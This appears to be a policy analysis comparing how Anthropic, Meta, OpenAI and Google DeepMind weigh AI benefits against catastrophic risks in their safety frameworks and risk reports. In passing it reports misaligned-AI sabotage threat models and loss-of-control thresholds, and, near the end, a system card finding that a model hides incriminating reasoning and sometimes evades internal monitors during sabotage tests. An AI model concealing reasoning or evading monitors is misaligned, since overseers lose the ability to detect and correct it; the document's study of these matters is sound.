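The last argument for a selective framework is that others handle the risks it leaves out. Meta writes that catastrophic harms that are gradual or partly repairable are still serious, and that its "other safety and integrity processes" address them. OpenAI likewise says that its wider safety work addresses many risks below its threshold for severe harm. Laws cover some of the remaining risks. This division of labour makes sense because fraud investigators know more about fraud than biosecurity experts do. For a release decision, the important questions are whether any of those processes can stop a launch and whether outsiders know what would trigger that.

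Meta requires every new launch across the company to pass a review, which must show before launch that risks are sufficiently mitigated. In principle, this review could hold back a model over a harm that the framework leaves out. But where Meta describes its governance and thresholds, it does not say how much harm of that kind would be too much. For catastrophic risks, by contrast, it publishes three bands and the action that follows from each. Meta's reviewers may have detailed criteria for other harms, but outsiders cannot check whether they applied them.

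OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is a better test, because the company moved this risk from one process to another. The first version of the Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion, and OpenAI had said it would not release a model posing more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025), so a high enough persuasion rating could have blocked a launch. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the new criteria. The company said it would instead use rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

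These measures can work against a propagandist with an account, because OpenAI can detect the campaign and close the account. But they apply mostly after release, and they depend on the company running the model on its own computers, so they would offer much less protection if a developer let people download the model and run it themselves.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, brings manipulation back as one of four "systemic" risks. OpenAI describes three tiers of model capability, with examples, for each of the other three: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. It sets no tiers for manipulation. Instead, a single paragraph describes its approach as exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Under a general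 rule, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, so manipulation could in principle stop a launch, but without tiers, nobody outside the company can tell what finding would be enough to do so.

OpenAI has a fair point that an influence campaign is easier to see in real use than in a laboratory, but it could still publish a criterion based on evidence from real use. For instance, it could commit to delaying a more persuasive model if monitoring of the previous one found more campaigns than OpenAI's investigators could stop.

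The law also leaves gaps in this division of labour. *The Human Utility Factor* notes that the AI Act treats the use of AI in employment decisions as high-risk. That covers software that ranks job applicants, but not an employer who stops hiring because a general-purpose model now does the work. The paper also finds no enforcement trigger tied to overall welfare in any framework that mentions labour. A company can reasonably say that unemployment is a matter for governments, but it cannot then treat the harm as dealt with when it weighs the productivity gains from the same model.

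## How Anthropic weighs benefits against catastrophic risk

Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain whether benefits justify the risks it has identified, so its documents are the best place to check for a mismatch in scope. The mismatch exists, but it is smaller and odder than critics describe. The benefits Anthropic formally weighs are much narrower than better medicine for everyone, but its list of risks is still too short to support its conclusion about society as a whole.

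### From a fixed rule to a weighing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with the "transformative benefits" the company expected from AI, including faster science, better healthcare and education, and new kinds of creative work. The thresholds that followed covered two areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI that does AI research. Anthropic monitored cyberattack capabilities but set no threshold for them. In a footnote, it said it had left out persuasion because it did not yet understand that capability well enough.

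Benefits, however large, played no part in the release rule, although this looks like the mismatch that critics describe. Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the required safeguards were in place. The company wrote that it had "weighed the risks and benefits of frontier model development" when it designed these standards. It didn't show the weighing, so readers cannot tell which benefits or harms it considered.

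Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) changed the company's rule on pausing development. Earlier versions, GovAI explains, committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic now argues that promising to keep its own risks acceptable, whatever its competitors do, could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones paused and others continued. The company therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and promises to publish its reasoning about whether to continue development.

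Anthropic thus moved benefits from the preamble into the decision. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2. It no longer opens with healthcare and education, although that passage remains on the web page. In the new introduction, Anthropic writes that it aims to ensure, from the perspective of the world at large, that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". Taken literally, this covers every cost to anyone. The policy requires a narrower determination, of whether "corresponding benefits" justify the "identified risks", which are the catastrophic risks that Anthropic has chosen to assess.

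Anthropic does not define "corresponding" in the policy, so the word could mean benefits of similar scope or only benefits that come from the same models. If it means similar scope, Anthropic already has a rule that requires matching scope.

The list of risks changed too. Version 3.4 covers chemical and biological weapons but has no threshold for nuclear or radiological ones, and it no longer includes cyberattack, even as a capability to watch. Misaligned AI that might sabotage a company or government relying on it now has its own category. Automated research now covers fields beyond AI, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. As thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the threshold for novel weapons is narrower because it now considers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts, not other ways a model might help.

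### What the February 2026 report counts as a benefit

In the benefits section of its first risk report, which runs to about four pages, Anthropic counts only its "differential impacts", meaning what it contributes beyond the rest of the industry. It does not forecast cured diseases. In effect, it considers what the world would lose if Anthropic stopped developing frontier AI and its rivals continued.

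Anthropic describes three kinds of contribution. First, it puts extra effort into uses it considers especially beneficial, such as life sciences, education and healthcare. It gives nonprofits discounts of 70 to 75 per cent, and reports that more than 10,000 scientists had used its connectors to scientific literature in the previous 28 days. Second, it tries to make safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy and governments to require. Third, it informs the public and lawmakers, for instance with data on how AI could affect jobs. Much of the claimed benefit therefore consists of making AI less dangerous.

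This method lets Anthropic fairly leave ordinary job losses out of its risks, as long as it also leaves ordinary productivity gains out of its benefits. Suppose an accountant uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to finish her work faster. If Anthropic closed, she could switch to a rival's model and lose very little, so Anthropic gets almost no credit for the time she saved. Likewise, it bears little blame if her firm then hires fewer juniors, because the firm would have done so with the rival's model anyway.

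The defence does not work for the uses that Anthropic promotes. If extra effort in healthcare and education leads more clinics and schools to use Claude, it will produce benefits but also more mistaken diagnoses and more pupils who let a model do their homework. The report counts the effort as a benefit but does not assess those harms.

Anthropic's treatment of employment is stranger, because it counts its publications on AI and the job market as a benefit but doesn't include job losses among the risks it assesses. It therefore takes credit for studying a harm that it leaves out of the comparison. The research may well be useful, but a reader who wants to know whether the benefits of AI development to society outweigh the harms also needs an estimate of the job losses.

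Anthropic states its determination in two sentences. It believes that the risk from each priority threat model is low, with a caveat about its role in speeding up the industry. It concludes that its development and deployment to date pass "a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do beneficial things. It does not compare specific benefits with specific risks. The report also departs slightly from the policy's question, which is about the benefits of Anthropic's models, by mostly describing the benefits of Anthropic's existence.

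Anthropic has a reason to keep its benefits section brief, since a modest benefit is enough to outweigh a small harm. It writes that the section "may become more load-bearing" if risks rise. But this reasoning holds only if the harms the report omits are also small, and the report does not examine them.

### How Anthropic chose its risks

In an appendix, Anthropic lists work on many harms outside the report's main categories, including child safety, political bias, self-harm, users' delusions and the effects of AI on jobs. It then argues that concentrating on a few risks produces better safeguards than spreading its staff across many. It gives priority to threats that meet these criteria:

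- The possible damage is large and reasonably likely.
- AI clearly adds to the danger from other technologies and background conditions.
- The scenario is plausible in light of history. Attacks that have been rare or mild in the past rank lower unless AI is likely to change the pattern.
- Other considerations support it, such as whether work on the threat would help with others, and whether the harm would arrive with little warning.

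These criteria do not obviously exclude mass unemployment. The damage could be large, AI would clearly be responsible, and many people think it likely. Anthropic could make a reasonable case for leaving it out, since past technologies mostly moved workers into new jobs and unemployment figures would give some warning. But the company applies the criteria only in its sections on the threats it selected, so readers can see why the report includes those threats but not why it leaves out others.

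In a footnote to the first criterion, Anthropic defines expected damage as the probability of each harm times its size, added up over all possible harms, and says it sometimes makes rough estimates of this kind. It applies the idea even to sabotage, a very indirect danger. Anthropic reasons that if sabotage by AI made a global catastrophe 50 per cent more likely, the expected harm of sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophe itself. Anthropic could also roughly estimate the harm from fraud or lost jobs, which weakens the argument that such harms can be omitted because they are hard to estimate.

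### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second report under the new policy on August 14, covering the period to July 15. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also rated the risk from automated research as low, up from very low in February. The company was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased internal model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in capability.

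Anthropic again concluded that its continued development passed a cost-benefit test. According to thezvi, the benefits section is longer than February's and mentions the company's restraint as well as its research. Anthropic cited its delay and special programme for the Mythos Preview model, and its refusal to cross certain lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also cited its support for state safety laws, its work on the character and welfare of its models, and its engagement with labour market disruption. Counting the labour market work as a benefit repeats the February problem, because the assessed risks still do not include job losses.

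Anthropic may have counted some of these benefits twice. It listed its robust safeguards as a benefit, but safeguards on its own models have already lowered its risk ratings. They are a further benefit only if they also make other companies' models safer. The February report explicitly presented the work as a way to develop practices that others could adopt.

The report also contains a rare numerical estimate of a risk. For a new biological weapon much worse than COVID-19, Anthropic multiplied three probabilities. According to thezvi, these were a 1 to 10 per cent chance that any one well-resourced group makes a serious attempt, a 1 to 10 per cent chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5 to 20 per cent chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 1 in 200,000 for each group, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 500.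 Anthropic's total ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would follow if there were ten such groups.

Even these small probabilities imply a large expected cost. Anthropic estimated that a 1 per cent annual chance of another COVID-19 could mean expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars a year or more. Its high-end figure is a 0.2 per cent annual chance of something at least ten times as damaging, which implies at least twice as much expected damage. That figure presumably covers the whole threat, and Anthropic's models would account for only part of it. Still, "low risk" here is compatible with very large expected damage, and Anthropic gives no comparable figure for the benefits it lists. thezvi also thinks several of the probabilities are much too low, especially the one for accidental use.

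The August report was much more candid about risks than the February report was about benefits. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its filters for biological weapons had not run on some contractors' traffic for almost a year, a gap that affected about 133 million exchanges. The February report's benefits section has no examples of benefits that failed to materialize, such as a discount that nobody used or a safety practice that no competitor copied.

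### The claims side by side

The table sorts the main claims in both reports by the six dimensions of scope. Anthropic does not use these headings, so some entries are interpretations.

| Claim | People affected | Level | Causal pathway | Time horizon | Baseline | Standard of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit: uses in science, health and education | Scientists, nonprofits and those they serve | Use | Discounts, tools and partnerships | Under way, with growth expected | The industry without Anthropic | Examples and a count of users |
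| Benefit: safety practices that others can copy | Potentially everyone | Society | Rivals or regulators adopt them | Past work and future hopes | The industry without Anthropic | A list of published methods |
| Benefit: informing the public and lawmakers | Potentially everyone | Society | Research, advice and support for laws | Past work and future hopes | The industry without Anthropic | A list of publications and activities |
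| Benefit: restraint (August) | Potential victims of misuse | Use | Delayed release and limits on some uses | Decisions already made | Apparently a less careful company | A record of decisions |
| Risk: sabotage by misaligned AI | Potentially everyone | Use, with effects on society | Eight pathways, mostly inside AI companies and governments | Present models and their influence on later ones | Rivals' models, and a whole industry like Anthropic | Tests, monitoring and argument |
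| Risk: automated research | Potentially everyone | Society, but measured inside the company | Faster research creates new threats or shifts power | Present models | As for sabotage | Tests and judgement |
| Risk: known chemical or biological weapons | Victims of an attack | Use | Individuals or small groups get help from a model | Present models | As for sabotage | Tests, attempts to defeat safeguards, monitoring |
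| Risk: novel chemical or biological weapons | Potentially everyone | Use | An expert-backed team designs a weapon | Present models | As for sabotage | Tests and rough probabilities |
| Risk: speeding up the industry | Potentially everyone | Society | Rivals copy models and research, and investment grows | Open-ended | The industry without Anthropic | Judgement, with no rating |

Anthropic uses different baselines for benefits and risks. It claims only the benefits that it adds to the industry. For each main risk, it considers both what its own systems add and what the danger would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The second measure makes the risks look larger relative to the benefits, so the difference in baselines partly disadvantages Anthropic, contrary to what critics would expect.

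The last row is the natural counterpart to the benefits. Anthropic believes it can influence competitors and lawmakers because its models are among the best in the world. For the same reason, its models are worth copying and its rivals hurry to keep up. Both effects spread across society through many routes, and neither is easy to measure. In February, Anthropic called the acceleration factors "meaningful caveats" to its conclusions about low risk. But it did not rate them or discuss how much acceleration would cancel the benefits of its influence, even though the determination depends more on that comparison than on anything in the weapons chapters.

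### What counts against a simple charge

Anthropic's policy defines catastrophic risk as risk of the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", which covers more than a few technical accidents. Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning and sets no fixed threshold of deaths or dollars. In that respect, its own definition is more open than the one it recommends for legislation, which is in line with California's SB 53.

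In the February report, Anthropic also warned that automated research could upset the balance of power "both within and between nations" even if people kept control of the AI. This is a systemic social harm that no single model output would cause.

The tests are narrower than the description, since Anthropic currently evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess than other fields. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The new pace must be double both the rate the company would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without significant AI contributions to the research. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must point to further acceleration.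 A steady or slowing overall pace does not qualify, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. In the policy's example, developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, they would fit two such years into one and gain 81-fold. These are reasonable measures of how quickly danger might arrive, but they do not show who would gain or lose power. thezvi adds that the safeguards Anthropic plans for this threshold do not address concentration of power.

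Anthropic has been more consistent in its openness about absolute risk. It promises to acknowledge significant risks from its models even when competitors' models make its own contribution look small. If a decision to continue relies heavily on that comparison with competitors, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, must approve the risk report.

Anthropic can fairly say that other teams handle other harms, and the February report does not hide its focus on catastrophic risks. But the determination at the end of the report uses none of those teams' work, so Anthropic claimed more than it had examined when it used the phrase "societal cost-benefit test".

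thezvi finds a similar gap inside the misalignment chapter, where Anthropic argues that its eight pathways to sabotage are enough. A company that has prepared for eight dangers, thezvi objects, cannot infer much about a ninth that it did not think of. This makes the problem of pathways harder to fix, since adding job losses and fraud to the list would still leave out whatever nobody had foreseen.

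Outside reviewers have examined parts of the risk assessment. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did not think the February report adequately supported its very low risk rating for automated research. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but found that they might already have crossed the threshold. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another chapter. All three reviews cover risk chapters, so the benefits did not get the same scrutiny.

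### Where the broader benefits went

Anthropic now makes its large claims about society in other documents. Anthropic (2026) published a *Public Benefit Report* on its progress toward its charter, organised around five goals for the world, including stronger democracy and shared prosperity. Most of its examples have already happened. The World Health Organization's Africa office, for instance, uses Claude to produce its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a full day. The baseline here is life without Claude, which gives Anthropic more credit than the differential method does.

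The documents differ sharply on cyberattack. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* counts more than 33,000 serious software flaws that defenders found with Claude before attackers could exploit them. The same ability helps attackers, but the August risk report doesn't include cyberattack among its threat models, an omission that thezvi calls odd. Anthropic hasn't ignored the danger, since it tests cyber capabilities in its system cards. The difference also isn't necessarily a scope shift, because the *Public Benefit Report* measures progress toward a mission, while the risk report supports decisions about development.

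In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), combines broad benefits and narrower risks in a single argument. He opens with benefits in medicine, science, poverty reduction and the quality of human life. His first examples of risk are cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control. He also rejects weighing AI's benefits against a fixed quantity of risk, because developers and governments can make the risk larger or smaller. This is a good argument for better safeguards, but it cannot replace the weighing, because Anthropic's policy still requires a judgement about the risks that remain after safeguards.

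### A forecast for investors

In the second amendment to the prospectus for its share offering, filed on November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met its risk threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In an earlier amendment, it had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that the company based its finding on its general pace of progress and its expectations for later models, not on evidence from the models it already had.

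The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the filing, concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the card covers one model while the filing is about where the company's research is heading. Comparing them requires checking the time horizon of each first.

The finding also weakens a common defence of using different kinds of evidence for risks and benefits, which is that developers must measure risks but can only forecast benefits. Anthropic's threshold lets the company act on what it expects as well as what it observes, and it did so here. Anthropic could use forecasts of other harms in the same way, with the same warnings about uncertainty.

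In February, Anthropic wrote that its benefits section would matter more as risks rose. The August report still rated the risk from automated research as low, but it covered the company's models only up to July 15. The next report is due by mid-February 2027 under the policy's timetable. If Anthropic then judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on comparisons with competitors to justify continuing, the policy requires it to analyse the benefits of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier, and a list of discounts, publications and good decisions would not be enough.

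## How Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set the scope of benefits and risks

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a judgement on whether benefits justify risks. Meta and OpenAI instead give benefits little weight in their release rules, though both open their frameworks by promising benefits to all of humanity. The two companies use almost the same tests to choose which risks to assess, so a reader can apply those tests to the promised benefits as well.

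### Meta's four tests

Meta begins version 2 of its framework with a vision of bringing "personal superintelligence to everyone", so that people can direct it towards what they value in their own lives. The second paragraph narrows the scope to three areas of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, and loss of control. Meta uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain that ability.

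Meta's framework includes a risk only if it passes all four tests in the table. Meta applies these tests only to risks. In the last column, we apply them to Meta's opening promise, replacing harmful effects with good ones.

| Test | What a risk must satisfy | Meta's promise under the same test |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace a causal pathway to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it | Fails as written, because Meta gives no pathway from the technology to better lives |
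| Catastrophic | The harm is large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible | Passes, if the counterpart is a very large and lasting good |
| Net new | Nobody could bring about the outcome now, at that scale or cost, without general-purpose AI | Unclear, because it depends on what people do with the technology |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the effects at once, or nobody can feasibly repair them | Fails, because the benefits would build up over time |

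Meta could fix the first failure for a single use, for instance by giving a tutoring model to some classes for a year and comparing their exam results with those of other classes. That pathway would be testable, but it would support a claim about pupils rather than about everyone. It is unclear whether Meta's claim passes the "net new" test, because Meta leaves each person to decide what the technology is for. A private tutor for every child might pass simply because it would be too expensive without AI, but many things people value don't need AI.

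The fourth test excludes the most risks, because Meta leaves gradual or partly repairable harms to its other processes. Later, when explaining why benefits are hard to quantify, Meta writes that both risks and benefits "emerge gradually, and often on different time horizons". It therefore recognises slow harms, but sets thresholds only for harms that are sudden or beyond repair.

Failing the fourth test is no reason to doubt a benefit, because the test picks out emergencies and benefits don't need an emergency plan. This difference between benefits and risks matters only when someone weighs slow benefits against sudden harms. Meta does not claim in the framework that superintelligence for everyone outweighs the dangers, and the vision statement on the first page is not a premise in a release decision.

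### What Meta changed between versions

Meta (2025) gave benefits a more definite role in version 1.1, which it called the Frontier AI Framework. In the section on thresholds, it promised to consider risks and benefits when deciding how to develop and release any model below the critical threshold. It also said it did not want to hold back models that posed no catastrophic risk and could bring "enormous benefits". Neither sentence appears in the threshold section of version 2, and Meta does not mention their removal in its log of key changes.

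Meta kept its separate benefits assessment, which is less than a page long, almost unchanged, although it shortened "tremendous potential" to "potential". Meta writes that AI has "clear benefits" for scientific research, but that their value is extremely difficult to quantify and also depends on other discoveries. It still thinks it should consider benefits in its decisions, partly so that it can choose safeguards that do not destroy them. But it gives no method for estimating a benefit and does not specify how large one must be to count.

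Meta treats cyberattack far more exactly. If a model scores below 75 per cent in every category of simple hacking challenge, with ten tries at each, it stays in the lowest risk band for the main hacking scenarios. If it scores higher, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and holds back that deployment until testers have tried the model on harder challenges. Meta thus requires a scenario it can simulate before it counts a risk, but it accepts a benefit to science as clear without quantifying it. This difference in the standard of evidence would matter a good deal if Meta used the benefit to justify a launch.

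Meta records a model's anticipated benefits during planning, but outsiders may not be able to see what it recorded. Meta promises a "preparedness report" with each release, covering test results, safeguards and the rationale for deployment in each risk area. The listed contents don't include benefits, though Meta could mention them in the rationale.

Two other changes brought Meta's risk claims closer in scope to ordinary benefit claims. One loosened the causal requirement. Under version 1.1, a model reached the critical threshold only if an attack scenario would not occur without that particular model. Few benefit claims would meet this standard, since a laboratory that finds a drug with one model could often have found it with another. Version 2 requires only that the model be a material factor in the scenario.

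Meta also changed the baseline. In version 1.1, it asked whether an outcome was already possible with "existing tools and resources", which by 2025 could include a rival's chatbot. In version 2, it compares the outcome with what people could do without general-purpose AI. The promise of personal superintelligence seems to be based on the same comparison, so the baselines for benefits and risks now roughly match.

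### Scattered and gradual harms in Meta's framework

Under cyberattack, Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes covers large financial losses from automated fraud, extortion and scams, including schemes in which a criminal builds a relationship with the victim over a long period. No single victim's loss would be catastrophic, but the total could be when AI operates at scale, for example by creating and running tens of thousands of realistic social media and bank accounts.

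To assess this risk, Meta studies how scams work now, looks for the bottlenecks criminals face, and tests whether a model could remove them. The method does not depend on a single spectacular attack, and a company could adapt it to slower harms. For example, it could look for what still stops employers from replacing call-centre staff and test whether a new model removes that obstacle. Meta does not explain how fraud passes its fourth test. Presumably it passes because each victim feels the loss at once, but each worker who loses a job also feels that loss at once.

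Meta also found a way to address loss of control, even though it thinks many of the final harms may be impossible to foresee. Instead of listing those harms, it sets thresholds for the failure of two means of control: the ability to evaluate models before deployment and the ability to monitor them in operation. Companies could do something similar for social harms they leave out because nobody can predict their final form.

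Meta also describes a gradual harm in which people across society rely more on AI and may lose the skills they need to supervise it, until they can no longer intervene effectively. Though slow, this harm could pass the fourth test because it might be irreversible. Meta lists it among "emerging" outcomes that may be catastrophic but that evaluation methods cannot yet handle. Meta's headline benefit, a superintelligence for everyone, would presumably increase people's reliance on AI, and the risk arises from that same reliance. Meta has not yet set a threshold at which the risk would delay a launch.

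### OpenAI's criteria and its two definitions of severe harm

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a capability becomes a "Tracked Category", with thresholds and required safeguards, if its risk is measurable and meets Meta's four tests, which OpenAI words slightly differently. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's tests influenced its own. Three categories qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

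Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced a rewrite of this framework on August 18 because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still uses the old categories as headings for its capability tests.

OpenAI's second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, has a much lower threshold for severe harm than its Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. When it published the second document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the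 foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

The lower figures bring in less severe harms, but the phrase "single incident" limits how those harms can occur. A billion-dollar theft from one bank would clearly count, but a million separate frauds that cost their victims $1,000 each might not, even though the total loss is the same. OpenAI introduces the figures with "including", so its definition may allow for other severe harms, but Meta's fraud scenario explicitly covers scattered losses like these.

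These definitions help explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion from one framework and later included it, as harmful manipulation, in the other. When it removed the category, OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria persuasion failed, or publish an estimate of how much harm an election campaign run with AI might do. The second framework has a lower threshold for including a risk and has to satisfy European rules, so the change does not necessarily mean that OpenAI changed its mind about the danger.

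Besides removing persuasion and nuclear weapons from its tracked risks, OpenAI split up a category called "model autonomy". It kept self-improvement as a tracked risk but made two other abilities research topics: carrying out long tasks without direction, and self-copying and acquiring resources. OpenAI said the threat models for these two abilities were not mature enough.

Fortune reported that some experts praised OpenAI's changes for their clearer risk categories and new emphasis on threats such as models that evade safeguards, while others, including Steven Adler, voiced concerns. thezvi described key risk areas as "downgraded and excluded" and warned that OpenAI's log of the changes was incomplete. Readers therefore need to compare the two versions directly to see how the scope of the risks has changed.

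### How benefits enter OpenAI's rules

OpenAI writes in both frameworks that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In the Preparedness Framework, it describes its purpose as safely unlocking the beneficial uses of AI. These statements are as broad as Meta's, but they have no formal role in the release rule.

That rule depends on the judgement of the Safety Advisory Group, the company leaders who oversee the framework. To decide whether safeguards are sufficient, the group considers the model's capability level, the related threat models, the strength of the safeguards, and the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI does not include usefulness among these considerations, so a more useful model has to meet the same standard as a less useful one.

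The critics' charge therefore does not apply to the rule itself, but benefits could still influence the decision informally. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves room for judgement, and OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations. The company has promised to publish its reasoning for major deployments, along with any other decisive context about a model's development or capabilities. If an expected medical breakthrough decided the outcome, OpenAI would arguably have to disclose it under that promise.

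OpenAI's baseline for risk can also change. When it decides which risks to track, it compares them with what people could do using the tools of 2021. But if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, though only if doing so does not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

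These conditions prevent the worst abuses, but OpenAI could still measure risks and benefits against different baselines. If it called its added risk small because a rival's model was already available, it would need to measure any benefits it cited against the same baseline, since scientists could use the rival's model too.

### Google DeepMind and structural risks

The clearest mismatch in scope is in Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper on AGI safety, where the company claims that AGI's benefits outweigh its risks. Google DeepMind divides severe risks into four areas. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, and misalignment is when the AI knowingly does something its developer did not intend. Mistakes are harms that the AI causes without realising it. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, so changing one person or one model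 would not have prevented the harm.

The paper offers technical methods for only the first two areas. It excludes structural risks because the category is very large, each risk may need its own solution, and a developer can do little about problems that require new norms or institutions.

These are good reasons for limiting a paper on technical methods, but they also apply to the benefits. Higher living standards across the world would depend on how governments tax and spend, whether firms pass on lower costs, and whether poor countries can afford the technology. No developer controls those things, and each would need its own solution. The researchers count these benefits but set aside harms that also depend on institutions. They are open about the exclusion, but the claim that benefits outweigh risks needs support from an analysis of all four areas.

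Google DeepMind's release policy covers a different set of risks from its paper. The company added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), which is listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably follow.

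OpenAI had removed persuasion from its tracked risks only five months earlier. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both concentrate on severe harm, yet they reached opposite conclusions about whether manipulation belonged in their main frameworks. The difficulty of measuring persuasion therefore cannot fully explain why a company leaves it out. Google DeepMind's threshold covers only part of the structural problem because it concerns a person who misuses a model. A general loss of trust in what people read could occur without misuse.

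### GPT-6 Astra and its system card

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and published the launch announcement and the system card separately. Comparing the two is a good way to check whether the scope of OpenAI's claims shifts between documents.

Most of the launch claims were about the model or its users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98 per cent on a very hard mathematics benchmark and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, carried the slogan "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you." According to NDTV, OpenAI said the model could cut an apartment search from six hours to under ten minutes. In a post for businesses, OpenAI described customers who used Astra to find discrepancies in financial statements and make slides that better fitted their brand.

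These benefits are modest compared with a cure for cancer, and tests or customers' experience could confirm them. Claims around the launch were larger. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the model a "generational leap" and said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Because OpenAI's mission is to make AGI benefit all of humanity, that claim has consequences for society, but Brockman left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

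The seven points in the safety overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover cyberattack, resistance to attempts to defeat safeguards, alignment, monitoring, the difficulty of monitoring this model, behaviour in browsers and workplaces, and higher-risk conversations. The card is broader than the Preparedness Framework because OpenAI also tests for harms to individual users. For people under 18, these include emotional reliance on the model, eating disorders and self-harm.

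None of the seven points concerns people whose work Astra might replace, although a model that can do anything a person does on a computer obviously affects people who do such work for a living. Workplaces come up only as settings in which the model might make an unauthorised transaction, lose data or get around controls. OpenAI's public policy agenda of June 2026 does cover the subject, and has separate headings for workforce and economic transition, education, and deepfakes (OpenAI, 2026). But a policy agenda is written for lawmakers, so it is unlikely to contain a condition that would delay a product.

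A reader would therefore need three documents to compare the benefit of faster office work with its main social harm. The documents differ in scope, but this is a scope shift only if OpenAI uses them to support the same conclusion. The launch announcement promotes the product, and the card explains why OpenAI considers its safeguards adequate. In the safety overview, OpenAI does not argue that faster office work justifies the remaining risk of cyberattack. The case for a scope shift would be stronger if OpenAI cited the launch benefits to defend the release.

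The documents differ more clearly in how they present safety. In the launch announcement, OpenAI called Astra the most aligned model in the world. The card has evidence of improvement, including a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But in the card OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade internal monitors when testers ask it to attempt sabotage. Six days after the launch, the company added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in every setting. The announcement gives the ranking without these limits.

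### Where the scopes match

OpenAI's benefit and risk claims about Astra match best in cybersecurity. The company advertised the model's ExploitBench score as an achievement and treated the same kind of skill as a danger in its account of the Critical threshold. Both claims concern what the model can do, and both are supported by test results. OpenAI also acted on this link between benefit and risk. According to NDTV, it initially restricted the most advanced cyber capabilities and gave trusted defenders access through a special programme.

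OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also introduces each tracked capability with a good use and a bad one. Biological skill can lead to discoveries and cures, but it can also make weapons easier to build. Cyber skill can help people protect vulnerable systems or attack them. The comparison is reasonably fair because both uses depend on the same ability, but OpenAI sets thresholds only for the bad use.

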